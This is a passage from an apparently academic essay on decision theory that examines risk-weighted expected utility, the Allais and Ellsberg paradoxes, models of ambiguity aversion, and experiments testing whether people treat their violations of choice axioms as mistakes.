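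The series may also be too short. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can pay for surgery that will certainly cure one person of blindness, or for lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101. He says that a donor with r(p) = p² would switch to lobbying if she faced the choice 11 times. That number is too low, because 11 attempts at lobbying have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone. She would value that chance at 1.1 certain cures, whereas surgery would cure 11 people for certain. By the REU formula, she would need to face the choice more than 300,000 times before switching. This correction supports Wilkinson's argument, since it means that a moderately cautious donor could choose surgery all her life.

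Wilkinson adds that more extreme risk functions can preserve caution even in long series. This works less well for Samuelson's bet, where the average gain is large compared with the spread. Someone with r(p) = pᵏ needs a k above 1,000 to refuse a hundred of those bets, and would then also refuse to risk a dollar on a single coin flip for all the money in the world. Rabin found a similar absurdity in expected utility theory, except that here caution about many small bets implies absurd caution about one.

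The colleague might have a better reason to refuse a single bet. Stefánsson (2018) suggests that refusing seems rational if, for example, the pain of losing $100 is stronger than the joy of winning $200. Someone who feels this way could still accept a hundred bets if he will learn only the total, since he will probably never feel a loss. But the pain, like regret, belongs in the outcomes, so this reason doesn't favour REU.

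### Unlimited weight on the worst case

A cautious person could also escape the long-run argument by giving the worst outcome unlimited weight. She would refuse any series of Samuelson's bets, however long, because each bet lowers the worst possible total by $100. Easwaran's extension of REU does this by letting the risk function rise to infinity instead of stopping at 1, for example with R(p) = −ln(1 − p). Other outcomes then matter only when two gambles have the same worst outcome.

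Easwaran contrasts this rule with maximin and with leximin, which compares two gambles only at the worst point where they differ. Suppose one gamble has even chances of 2 and 0, and another has equal chances of 2, x and 0, where x is between 0 and 2. Maximin ranks them equally, and leximin ranks the second higher however small x is, because it has a lower chance of 0. Under Easwaran's rule, the ranking also depends on how good the other outcomes are. With R(p) = −ln(1 − p), the second gamble is better only if x is above about 0.83, whereas a risk-neutral person would require x to be above 1.

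The rule also produces the Allais choices. It favors A over B because A has a higher minimum. C and D have the same minimum, but with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, D scores about 0.211 and C about 0.117, so the rule favors D. But someone who followed the rule would also refuse to exchange a sure dollar for B. When two options share a worst outcome, such as death, halving its probability adds the same weight whether the probability falls from 50% to 25% or from two in a billion to one in a billion. A small errand that doubled a negligible risk of death could therefore be unacceptable to her.

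Easwaran's extensions allow unlimited weight on the best outcome, the worst outcome, or both. If both get unlimited weight, the rule can't rank two gambles when one has the better maximum and the other the better minimum. Buchak's axioms exclude infinite weights, so anyone who adopts these extensions has to give up part of her theory.

### What carries over to other theories

Some of the trouble with planning depends on which theory replaces expected utility. Option B is a lottery between a sure million, which is option A, and the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By betweenness, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer the million to that gamble. The weighted-linear chooser does, since she values the gamble at 10/12, or about 0.83, and the million at 0.9. So she takes the million as she planned in the first Allais tree, where the REU maximiser abandoned her plan.

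But she gets into the same trouble in the second tree, as Raiffa's argument implies. She plans to gamble, because D is slightly better than C, but then wants the million once one of tickets 1–11 has come up. Replacing r with w therefore doesn't answer Gustafsson, though she can use the same defences of resolute choice as an REU maximiser.

The same is true of the reply to Samuelson that a gamble's parts may affect one another's value before any ticket is drawn. Weighted-linear utility relies on it too, because changing one outcome changes the denominator for all of them. Thoma's long-run argument also targets any theory that lets someone refuse one of Samuelson's bets but accept a hundred. By contrast, only rank-dependent theories need to explain why someone would pay to avoid a coin toss between two things she likes equally. A person who finds that absurd can still defend A and D, but we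 can no longer tell from her choices how much of her caution comes from her utilities and how much from the weights.

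## Can it be rational to avoid unknown probabilities?

In Allais's problems, every probability is known, so the dispute is over how much each should count. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some probabilities are unknown. Many people make choices in it that conflict with both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory.

### The urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody has revealed. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person can win $10 by betting on its colour:

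| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $10 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, a pattern called ambiguity aversion.

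Suppose that such a person had a probability P for each colour. Since she prefers red to black,

P(red) > P(black)

Since she prefers black or yellow to red or yellow,

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first preference. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

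Risk-weighted expected utility doesn't allow her choices either. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, a bet with probability p of winning is worth r(p). Because r is strictly increasing, the likelier win is always better, so her choices lead to the same contradiction. Weighted-linear utility fails for the same reason. Her choices also violate Buchak's axiom of strong comparative probability, because whether she would rather bet on red or on black depends on what yellow pays. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out that Ellsberg's problem challenges the assumption that probabilities can represent a person's beliefs at all. Someone could therefore accept all of Buchak's defence of the Allais choices and still think the Ellsberg choices are mistaken.

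### Three models of ambiguity aversion

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. It replaces the single probability function with a set C of them and values an act f by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over P in C of EU(f, P)

For the urn, let C contain every P that gives red 1/3, black anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. Then a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black 0, while a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 and a bet on black or yellow 2/3, so she makes Ellsberg's choices. Because the worst case differs from bet to bet, she judges the bet on black as if the 60 balls that aren't red were all yellow, and the bet on red or yellow as if they were all black.

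Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, replaces r(Pᵢ) in the REU formula with v(Eᵢ), the weight of the event that the act yields xᵢ or something better. An impossible event weighs 0, a certain one weighs 1, and no event weighs less than a part of it. The formula is then

CEU = u(x₁) + v(E₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + v(Eₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Suppose that red has a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/4 each, red or yellow 7/12, and black or yellow 2/3. She again makes Ellsberg's choices, because 1/3 exceeds 1/4 and 2/3 exceeds 7/12. The separate weights of black and yellow add up to only 1/2, although black or yellow has a weight of 2/3. Maxmin gives the four bets the same values if the chance of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12, so neither theory requires her to assume the worst possible case.

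Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model, from 2005, lets her give probabilities μ₁, μ₂ and so on to the possible compositions of the urn. She works out a bet's expected utility for each composition, transforms it with an increasing function φ, and averages the results:

V(f) = μ₁φ(EU(f, P₁)) + μ₂φ(EU(f, P₂)) + …

If φ is a straight line, she maximises expected utility. If it is concave, she dislikes not knowing the true composition. Let φ be the square root, and suppose she thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. A bet on red is then worth 0.577 and a bet on black 0.408, while a bet on black or yellow is worth 0.816 and a bet on red or yellow 0.789. Her choices in this model don't depend only on the worst case, but someone who feels unable to give a probability to black may feel just as unable to give one to each composition.

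### When the evidence doesn't fix a probability

A defence of Ellsberg's choosers therefore has to explain why a rational person might lack a single probability. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites, when you have no idea what either word means. You might say 50%. But you could equally well distinguish four cases: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, the two classes don't overlap, or they overlap only partly. Giving each case the same probability makes the answer 25%. Savage's axioms allow any number, but you have no reason to pick one over another.

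They apply the argument to a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and she doesn't know the rates. Choosing a probability arbitrarily would make her consistent, but she could hardly defend her decision to bereaved parents by citing that number. Their earlier paper, *Rationality of Belief*, describes a student who is deluded even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. He is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist, and when he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors can't recognise his ideas.

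Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rational beliefs must be consistent with one another and supported by evidence. When there is too little evidence to meet both requirements, the official has to compromise. She can fall back on a default, such as standard medical practice, or guard against the worst case and violate the sure-thing principle. In their view, neither option is perfectly rational, but inventing a probability isn't either.

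This is a good argument against requiring everyone to have a precise probability, but a weaker one for avoiding unknown chances. Someone with no grounds for thinking that a third of the balls are black also has no grounds for acting as if none are.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) fills part of this gap by distinguishing two standards. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. In the model, the first standard favours f over g only when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every probability function in C. It doesn't rank red against black, because black is likelier than red on some functions in C and less likely on others. She still has to choose, so the paper adds a condition called Caution,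 which says that she takes an option with known chances unless she can justify the uncertain one to others. Given the model's other axioms, Caution leads to maxmin, and so to Ellsberg's choices.

Caution, which the paper acknowledges is extreme, provides most of the support for this conclusion. Without it, she could pick one probability function from C and maximise expected utility, and nobody could prove her wrong either. So the distinction supports the view that ambiguity aversion is permissible, but not the view that thin evidence requires it. Nehring is more critical of ambiguity aversion, which he calls only "semi-rational". He proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity.

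### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, who later used a decision tree against the Allais choices, answered Ellsberg in 1961 with a coin. Toss it, and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If b of the 90 balls are black, the chance of winning is

½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3

The unknown number b cancels out, so the toss is as good as a bet on red. Suppose she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, since she knows the same about both. By the independence axiom, a toss between those two bets is no better than either one, so a bet on red can't be better than a bet on black.

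A person who is averse to ambiguity will reject that use of independence. She thinks the toss is better than either colour because it hedges her bet. Any composition that is bad for one colour is good for the other. Under the maxmin rule, she values the toss at 1/3 and each colour at 0. She would therefore pay for a coin toss between two things she likes equally, whereas the REU maximiser would pay to avoid one.

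The hedge works only until the coin lands. If it lands heads, she holds a plain bet on black, which she values at 0, and she would like to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that such a person will want to commit to her bet before she learns how the coin landed. They think calling this irrational begs the question, because she wanted a known chance from the coin. This seems a fair answer, although it means she cares about the order in which she learns things.

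Raiffa's coin does limit which choices an aversion to unknown probabilities can justify. In Ellsberg's other problem, one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. A person may bet on either colour from either urn. She can get an exact 50% chance of winning from the second urn by tossing a coin to choose her colour, so paying extra for the first urn would waste money even if she dislikes unknown probabilities. She can't do this in the three-colour problem, because in the first choice she can bet on black but not on yellow.

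### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, make the most detailed attack on Ellsberg's choices. They call a choice rational if the person making it doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed, without getting any new information. Then they look for consequences of Ellsberg's choices that ought to embarrass a person who makes them.

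Suppose she wins $10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she learns this and then bets on red or black. A plan to bet on black amounts to the bet on black or yellow. If she values every dollar equally and follows the maxmin rule, this plan is worth $6.67 to her and a plan to bet on red is worth only $3.33, so she plans to bet on black. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow and revises each probability function in C, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. The bet on red is now worth at least $3.33, while the bet on black may be worth nothing, so she switches to red.

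She therefore faces the same difficulties as the REU maximiser in the Allais tree. If she foresees the switch, she will pay up to $3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange in someone whose only complaint was that she had too little information.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that she is not averse to information as such. Learning about the ball also makes her lose control of her later choice, and she weighs that loss against the value of the information. To separate the two, he changes the example so that information is useful. Without it, she must choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black alone. With it, she could bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black otherwise, which would raise her worst-case value from $3.33 to $6.67. If she could commit to that plan, she would gladly take the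 information. Since she can't, she expects to bet on red when the ball isn't yellow, so the information is worth nothing to her.

Siniscalchi's account of her reasoning is correct, but it doesn't settle whether she should have preferences that require her to commit herself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. His craving has a physical cause that he can't reason away, whereas her way of handling uncertainty is a mental tool that she could replace. Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to replace it. If she has reconsidered her preferences and kept them, she has nothing to be ashamed of by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own test.

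### Sticking to the bet on black

She could also keep to her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this would make her sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless she invests some money beforehand. If the price is $3, she invests, because $6.67 − $3 = $3.67, which is more than the $3.33 she could get from a bet on red. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, she bets on black, as planned. If the price is $4, she doesn't invest, and if the ball turns out not to be yellow, she bets on red, so money she can no longer recover seems to have changed her bet.

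Siniscalchi objects that the price affects only whether she invests. Her bet changes because of what yellow would have paid, and it would change even if investing were free. This answers the charge about sunk costs, but a prize she can no longer win still affects her decision, as it did for Machina's chooser.

Ambiguity raises a further problem, which Siniscalchi himself considers serious. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed that she should revise her beliefs in whatever way makes her plan still look best. To be willing to bet on black after investing $3, she has to discard every composition with fewer than 15 black balls. If she hadn't invested, she would have kept them all. She has learned the same thing in both cases, that the ball isn't yellow, and this doesn't justify ruling out those compositions in one case but not the other. An REU maximiser who sticks to her plan avoids this problem. She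 may let the lost prizes affect how much a chance counts, but she doesn't have to change her mind about how likely anything is.

Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, avoids distorting the decision maker's beliefs by separating what she prefers at each point from what she does. He imagines an adviser who lists the plans that no other plan dominates and then works backwards from the last choice. At each choice, she vetoes any plan that is worse than her best option from there by more than a fixed amount. At the start, she picks the best of the remaining plans. In the yellow-ball example, betting on black means accepting $0 instead of $3.33, so the plan survives only if she will tolerate a loss of at least $3.33. Otherwise she has to settle for red, and in some decision trees she may veto every plan on the list. Jaffray offers this as a practical method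 for reaching a compromise, but it gives her no reason to tolerate any loss, which was what Gustafsson asked for in the case of resolute choice.

### Wanting a known chance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject resolute choice for the urn, even though they accept something like it for fairness. Tossing the coin again if Bobbie wins would raise Robbie's overall chance to 3/4 and take away part of the chance Bobbie was given, so there is a reason to abide by the first toss. In the urn case, a person has no similar reason to stick to her plan after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Black or yellow had a known chance of 2/3 before the news, but afterwards a bet on black has a chance anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If she cares about known chances, she would be ignoring what she has learned by carrying on as planned.

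They conclude that she should plan from the start to bet on red, even though she would choose black or yellow over red or yellow if she had to decide once and for all. This means giving up reduction, as Segal did. They argue that this is justified because she knows she will receive relevant information before she has to choose. They also recommend giving up reduction for the Allais choices.

Bradley and Stefánsson trace both concern for fairness and ambiguity aversion to the attitude that each further bit of chance is worth less than the one before. If a 1/2 chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, then giving two people a 1/2 chance each is worth more than giving one of them the good for certain. Similarly, a known 1/3 chance of winning is worth more than an even gamble between no chance and a 2/3 chance. In the smooth model, the curve φ could describe this attitude.

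This explanation is attractive because it identifies something she wants, but it fits poorly with caution about known risks. Bob, who would pay only $3 for an even chance of $10, values a 50% chance of a prize at less than half the prize. Suppose a person's curve were p², like the REU maximiser's risk function. Red would be worth 0.111 to her. Black, which is equally likely to give her a 0 or a 2/3 chance, would be worth 0.222, so she would prefer the unknown chance. Someone who dislikes both known risks and unknown chances therefore needs either a more complicated curve or two separate attitudes.

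### First answers and second thoughts

In experiments where people can win money, most choose as Ellsberg predicted. The results are mixed when people can lose money, and in some studies most subjects prefer the unknown chance. This is a problem for the view that the usual choices reflect a considered policy, because a maxmin chooser avoids unknown chances of losing too.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that subjects are misapplying a good rule of thumb, which is to be wary of people who offer bets, because outside the laboratory they often know more about the odds or can influence them. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects, of different ages and in different countries, could all be making this mistake, and he notes that some experiments have tried to control for it. Suspicion would also be a poor reason to avoid the second urn in the two-urn problem, because a subject can't easily be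 cheated if she picks her colour after the urn is filled.

But repeating Ellsberg's experiment records only people's first answers, and both sides agree that what matters is what people think on reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the choices to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Charness, Karni and Levin found that this error became much less common when subjects could earn a little money or consult one another. A similar test for the urn would be to explain Raiffa's coin and the yellow-ball tree to people and then let them choose again. If most of them changed their choices, this would support the explanation that they had misapplied a rule. If most kept them, their choices would meet the subjective standard of rationality, though they still might not persuade anyone else.

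### Compared with the Allais choices

The defence of Ellsberg's choosers has an advantage over the defence of the Allais choices. In Allais's problems, a person knows all the probabilities but wants to weight them differently, and her opponent can say that the probabilities are already the right weights. In Ellsberg's problem, she can say that expected utility theory requires a probability she doesn't have. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that the standard theory doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

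This advantage is greatest where the evidence is poorest, as with the vaccine, and smallest for Ellsberg's urn. There, she knows exactly the same about black as about yellow, so 1/3 is a natural estimate for each, and she can get a real 1/3 chance of winning by letting Raiffa's coin choose between them. Her plans are also harder to defend than an REU maximiser's, because keeping to them may require her to believe different things on the same evidence. So the case for departing from expected utility theory seems stronger for the vaccine than for Allais's lotteries, but is probably weaker for the urn.

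## Do people regard their own violations as mistakes?

When Savage thought over his Allais choices, he changed one of them and said he had corrected an error. Several experimenters have tested whether other people would do the same. Their subjects make choices that break an axiom, consider the axiom or an argument for it, and choose again. Many change their choices, but the results differ on which axioms people come to accept, and the evidence that they come to accept independence is weak.

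### Arguing with the subjects

In an early experiment, published in 1968, MacCrimmon gave people problems likely to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). People who had violated transitivity tended to want to correct themselves. But people talking to an expert on decisions may change their answers out of embarrassment.

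In 1974, Slovic and Tversky had 29 subjects consider a prepared argument against what they had chosen. Violations were still the most common pattern afterward. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the group was too small to support firm conclusions.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 subjects and real money. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 30 pairs, including two pairs modelled on Allais's problems. Subjects then saw their answers to those two again, along with an argument against them, and made both choices a second time. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had respected it read Allais's case for taking the safer lottery in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. One of each subject's 32 choices, picked at random, determined their pay, which averaged about €13.

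Before reading the arguments, 60 of the 147 violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did, but many people had switched. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, while 33 of the 87 who read Allais's argument went on to violate the principle. Savage's argument was more effective, but violations stayed as common because the experimenters were also arguing for them. Only 17 people made the Allais choices both before and after reading the case against them, whereas 54 respected the principle both times.

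At first the violators were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. The experimenters knew of no argument for the reverse pattern, and 16 of the people who started with it switched to respecting the principle. This suggests that people drop a violation fairly easily when they have no reason for it. It also suggests that many find Allais's reasons acceptable once they hear them, though it doesn't show whether those reasons are good.

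### Asking about the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted to follow, so that any later conflict would be between a person's own answers and no expert would have to tell them they were wrong. Their 110 subjects, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, earned about $14 on average.

In the first stage, subjects saw simple pictures of six rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. Three of the rules were transitivity, the independence axiom and first-order stochastic dominance. A fourth, branch independence, is the sure-thing principle restated for lotteries with known probabilities, so the Allais choices violate it directly. The fifth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a person who picks one lottery out of three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. The last, consistency, requires the same choice whenever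 the same pair comes up.

For each rule, a subject decided whether to let it determine her choice or to choose herself. If she selected transitivity, for example, and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would give her A rather than C. Her decision could affect her pay. She also saw the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give her C rather than A. On average, subjects selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. The figures for independence were 83% and 14%.

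In the second stage, subjects chose among lotteries, many of them taken from experiments that had produced violations. People who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, while people who had not selected it did so 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third stage, the computer showed each subject every conflict between a rule she had selected and her choices. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. The table shows what people did, apart from a few who made some other change:

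| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person revises it after seeing both the rule and the violation. Overall, people changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule, which suggests that many violations are mistakes, although Nielsen and Rehbeck are cautious in their conclusions.

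The support for independence is much weaker, since people left almost half of their conflicts with it alone. But this doesn't show that they considered and rejected the axiom, because they left conflicts with dominance alone just as often and dropped dominance more often. Allais, Savage and Buchak all accept dominance, and few people would argue that these subjects had a good objection to it. Many probably didn't see how the rule applied to their choices, or had grown tired. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

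In a further online experiment with 500 people, 75% selected the independence axiom and 25% selected its opposite. People who had selected independence and then violated it changed their lottery choices in 31% of cases and dropped the axiom in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. So people were no more willing to change their choices to fit independence than to fit the opposite rule, which far fewer had selected.

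The online subjects also answered ten puzzles in which the tempting first answer is wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%). If careful thought led people to accept independence, one might expect the reverse. This is only a correlation, though, and someone can be good at puzzles without understanding mixtures of lotteries.

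A revision need not correct a mistake, either. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to fit it. Someone who is almost indifferent between two lotteries may use a rule to break the tie without thinking her first choice was wrong.

### Easier and harder axioms

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They compared how often people revised their choices to fit each standard axiom and how often they did so to fit its opposite, allowing for several answers coming from the same person. People favoured the standard axioms overall, but only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives had a clear advantage over their opposites when tested separately. Nielsen and Rehbeck's original statistical method would add branch independence, but that comparison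 rests on only 22 violations of the axiom and 8 of its opposite. Neither method found an effect for the independence axiom.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives but not independence. 78% selected the rule and 51% its opposite, so at least 29% selected both, which suggests that many people were confused or not paying attention. Those who selected the rule but violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was real but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the corresponding figures were 71% and 17%.

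Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for why violations of independence persist. People may reject the axiom, as the experiments with Allais's problems seem to suggest, or they may not see that they have broken it, because rules about mixtures of lotteries are hard to apply. The difference matters because someone who can't see the conflict hasn't made a judgement about it. The results for dominance favour the second explanation, at least for Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, since that rule also involved mixtures and people often left their violations of it unchanged.

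Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to make independence easier to understand by breaking it into six simpler axioms. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments that involved only 50% and 25% chances. Each axiom requires the same choice when a problem is presented in two ways, for example as a two-stage lottery and as a single-stage lottery with the same final chances. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either answer, both or neither.

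Of these students, 237 repeated the exercise a few weeks later. Between their first answers and their last, the share of comparisons in which they were inconsistent fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible cases. The invitation to reconsider rarely led to changes by itself, since students made changes only 1.9% of the time when their answers already agreed, against 46% when they conflicted. But students who see that they gave different answers to what looks like the same question may guess that the researchers want the answers to match.

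An REU maximiser with a curved risk function can't accept all of these axioms, because together with transitivity, completeness and continuity they imply expected utility theory. Repeated reconsideration reduced the students' violations of every axiom except the one that requires a person to choose the same way at a given point in a decision tree whether or not she can see the branches that did not happen.

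This exception is interesting because the axiom closely resembles separability, which Raiffa and Gustafsson use against the Allais choices and which Machina rejects. The students may not have shared Machina's reason for rejecting it. They may have compared each payoff with what they could have won on another branch, which is how Benjamin and colleagues interpret the axiom. Still, the result suggests that people may continue to care about lost possibilities even after thinking about it. Reconsidering made the students more consistent but had no clear effect on how cautious they were on average, although the estimates are imprecise.

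### Counting people who reject a rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the design of the Ohio experiment favoured the standard axioms. Showing people absurd rules may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. Only people who had selected a rule and then broken it could revise anything, so the results left out everyone who had never wanted the rule.

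They ran their own experiment in Bonn with 237 subjects, mostly students, who earned about €26 on average. It had no opposite rules, and all subjects could revise their answers, whether or not they had selected a rule or broken it. Subjects also saw all their choices about a rule together instead of one conflict at a time. The experiment covered dominance, transitivity, branch independence and consistency, which here meant treating two lotteries alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes. It didn't cover the full independence axiom because the experimenters wanted to avoid mixtures of lotteries.

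The experimenters also picked lotteries where regret could give people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a random number determines which column pays out:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery dominates the second. Both give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. Still, if the last column comes up, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the other would have paid €30. In choices like this one, 52% of subjects violated dominance at least once.

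Herweg and colleagues count a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person changes her choices to fit the rule and ends up wanting the rule. They count it as intentional if she goes on breaking the rule and ends up not wanting it. About a quarter of all cases fit one of these descriptions, and about 70% of those were intentional. For branch independence, there were 58 intentional violations and 6 mistakes.

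They could also classify a little under half of the subjects individually; the rest gave mixed or unclear responses. Of those classified, 24% never violated a rule, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% violated at least one rule on purpose and none by mistake. This last group, about 23% of all subjects, is a substantial minority who clearly rejected a rule.

### Why the results differ

At the start, 82% of subjects in the Ohio laboratory wanted their choices made according to branch independence, compared with only 40% in Bonn. For dominance, the figures were 90% and 83%. The absence of absurd rules in Bonn may explain part of the gap, but the Bonn experimenters also described the rules more precisely and called them "choice assistants", so the comparison can't show how much each change mattered.

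The share of violations that are intentional also depends heavily on whether we count people who never wanted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues left them out, the intentional share of clear violations fell from 91% to 63% for branch independence, from 73% to 43% for transitivity, and from 45% to 13% for dominance. We should leave them out if we want to know whether people who accept a rule try to keep to it, but we have to include them to know how many violators think they have done something wrong.

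Regret mattered less than one might expect. Another 112 subjects in Bonn saw the same lotteries with each one's prizes and probabilities listed separately, so they couldn't compare the prizes column by column. Nobody in this group violated dominance. But 87% of their clear violations of branch independence were still intentional, so the original display can't explain most of those violations.

The Bonn experiment may still overstate how many people reject the rules. Someone can decline to let a rule choose for her because she likes making her own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to select it. If she then breaks the rule without noticing its importance and changes nothing afterwards, the experiment counts her violation as intentional. In about 70% of the violations counted as intentional, the person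 had declined the rule at the start and never changed her mind about it.

Someone who breaks one of these rules about money because she wants to avoid regret also doesn't have to reject expected utility theory, since her regret can count as part of the outcomes.

### What people's second thoughts can show

The 17 people in Osnabrück who made the Allais choices again after reading Savage's argument are evidence against his claim that nobody would deliberately violate his axioms. A defender can reply that they did not understand the argument, which may be true of some of them. But if we always treat persistence as a sign of confusion, no experiment could count against the axiom. In a fairer test, people would explain the argument in their own words, or apply it to a new example, before choosing again.

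In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who correctly answered more questions about how the rules worked were more likely to select independence and less likely to select its opposite. This helps the axiom's defenders, because it suggests that understanding makes independence more attractive. But most people select the axiom before they see what it requires in a particular case, and the dispute is about whether they should still accept it after seeing this.

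Gilboa counts a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed, a test that Al-Najjar and Weinstein applied to Ellsberg's choices. By this test, Savage was irrational to choose D, because he came to regard it as an error, but someone who understood his argument and stood by D was not. The experiments can therefore help to identify which people made a mistake by their own standards, but they can't establish whether the Allais choices are rational in general, because different people may judge those choices differently.

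It is also doubtful that standing by a choice is enough to make it rational. In the Ohio experiment, people resolved about a fifth of their conflicts with dominance by dropping the rule, and nobody has concluded from this that dominated choices are rational. Allais's "experimental definition" of rationality had a similar problem, because it needed some independent way to tell whose judgement to trust.

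A revision doesn't always correct an error, either. In Osnabrück, 33 people who had followed the sure-thing principle violated it after they read a short argument for the Allais choices. If every change of mind after reflection corrects a mistake, these people were mistaken to follow the principle. A defender of independence will say that they were right the first time and that the argument misled them. But she then has to show what is wrong with the argument, which she can't do by counting the people it persuaded.

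## Can a chosen weighting of risk be told apart from a misjudged probability?

A person who stands by a cautious choice may still have misjudged the odds. Suppose she takes $40 for certain over a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. At least three explanations fit:

- She knows the coin is fair and values every dollar equally, but she has r(p) = p². The flip is worth r(0.5) × 100 = $25 to her.
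- She values every dollar equally and weights chances by their probabilities, but she thinks this coin lands heads only 25% of the time. The flip is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25.
- She knows the coin is fair and maximises expected utility, and the utility of a sum of money is its square root. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the utility of $25.

She would give up the flip for $25 in all three cases, so finding her exact price doesn't show whether she has the false belief that only the second explanation involves.

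### What more choices can show

We can detect the false belief by also offering a bet on tails. Someone who thinks heads has a 25% chance values a bet that pays $100 on heads at $25 and one that pays $100 on tails at $75. The REU maximiser and the person with square-root utilities both value each bet at $25.

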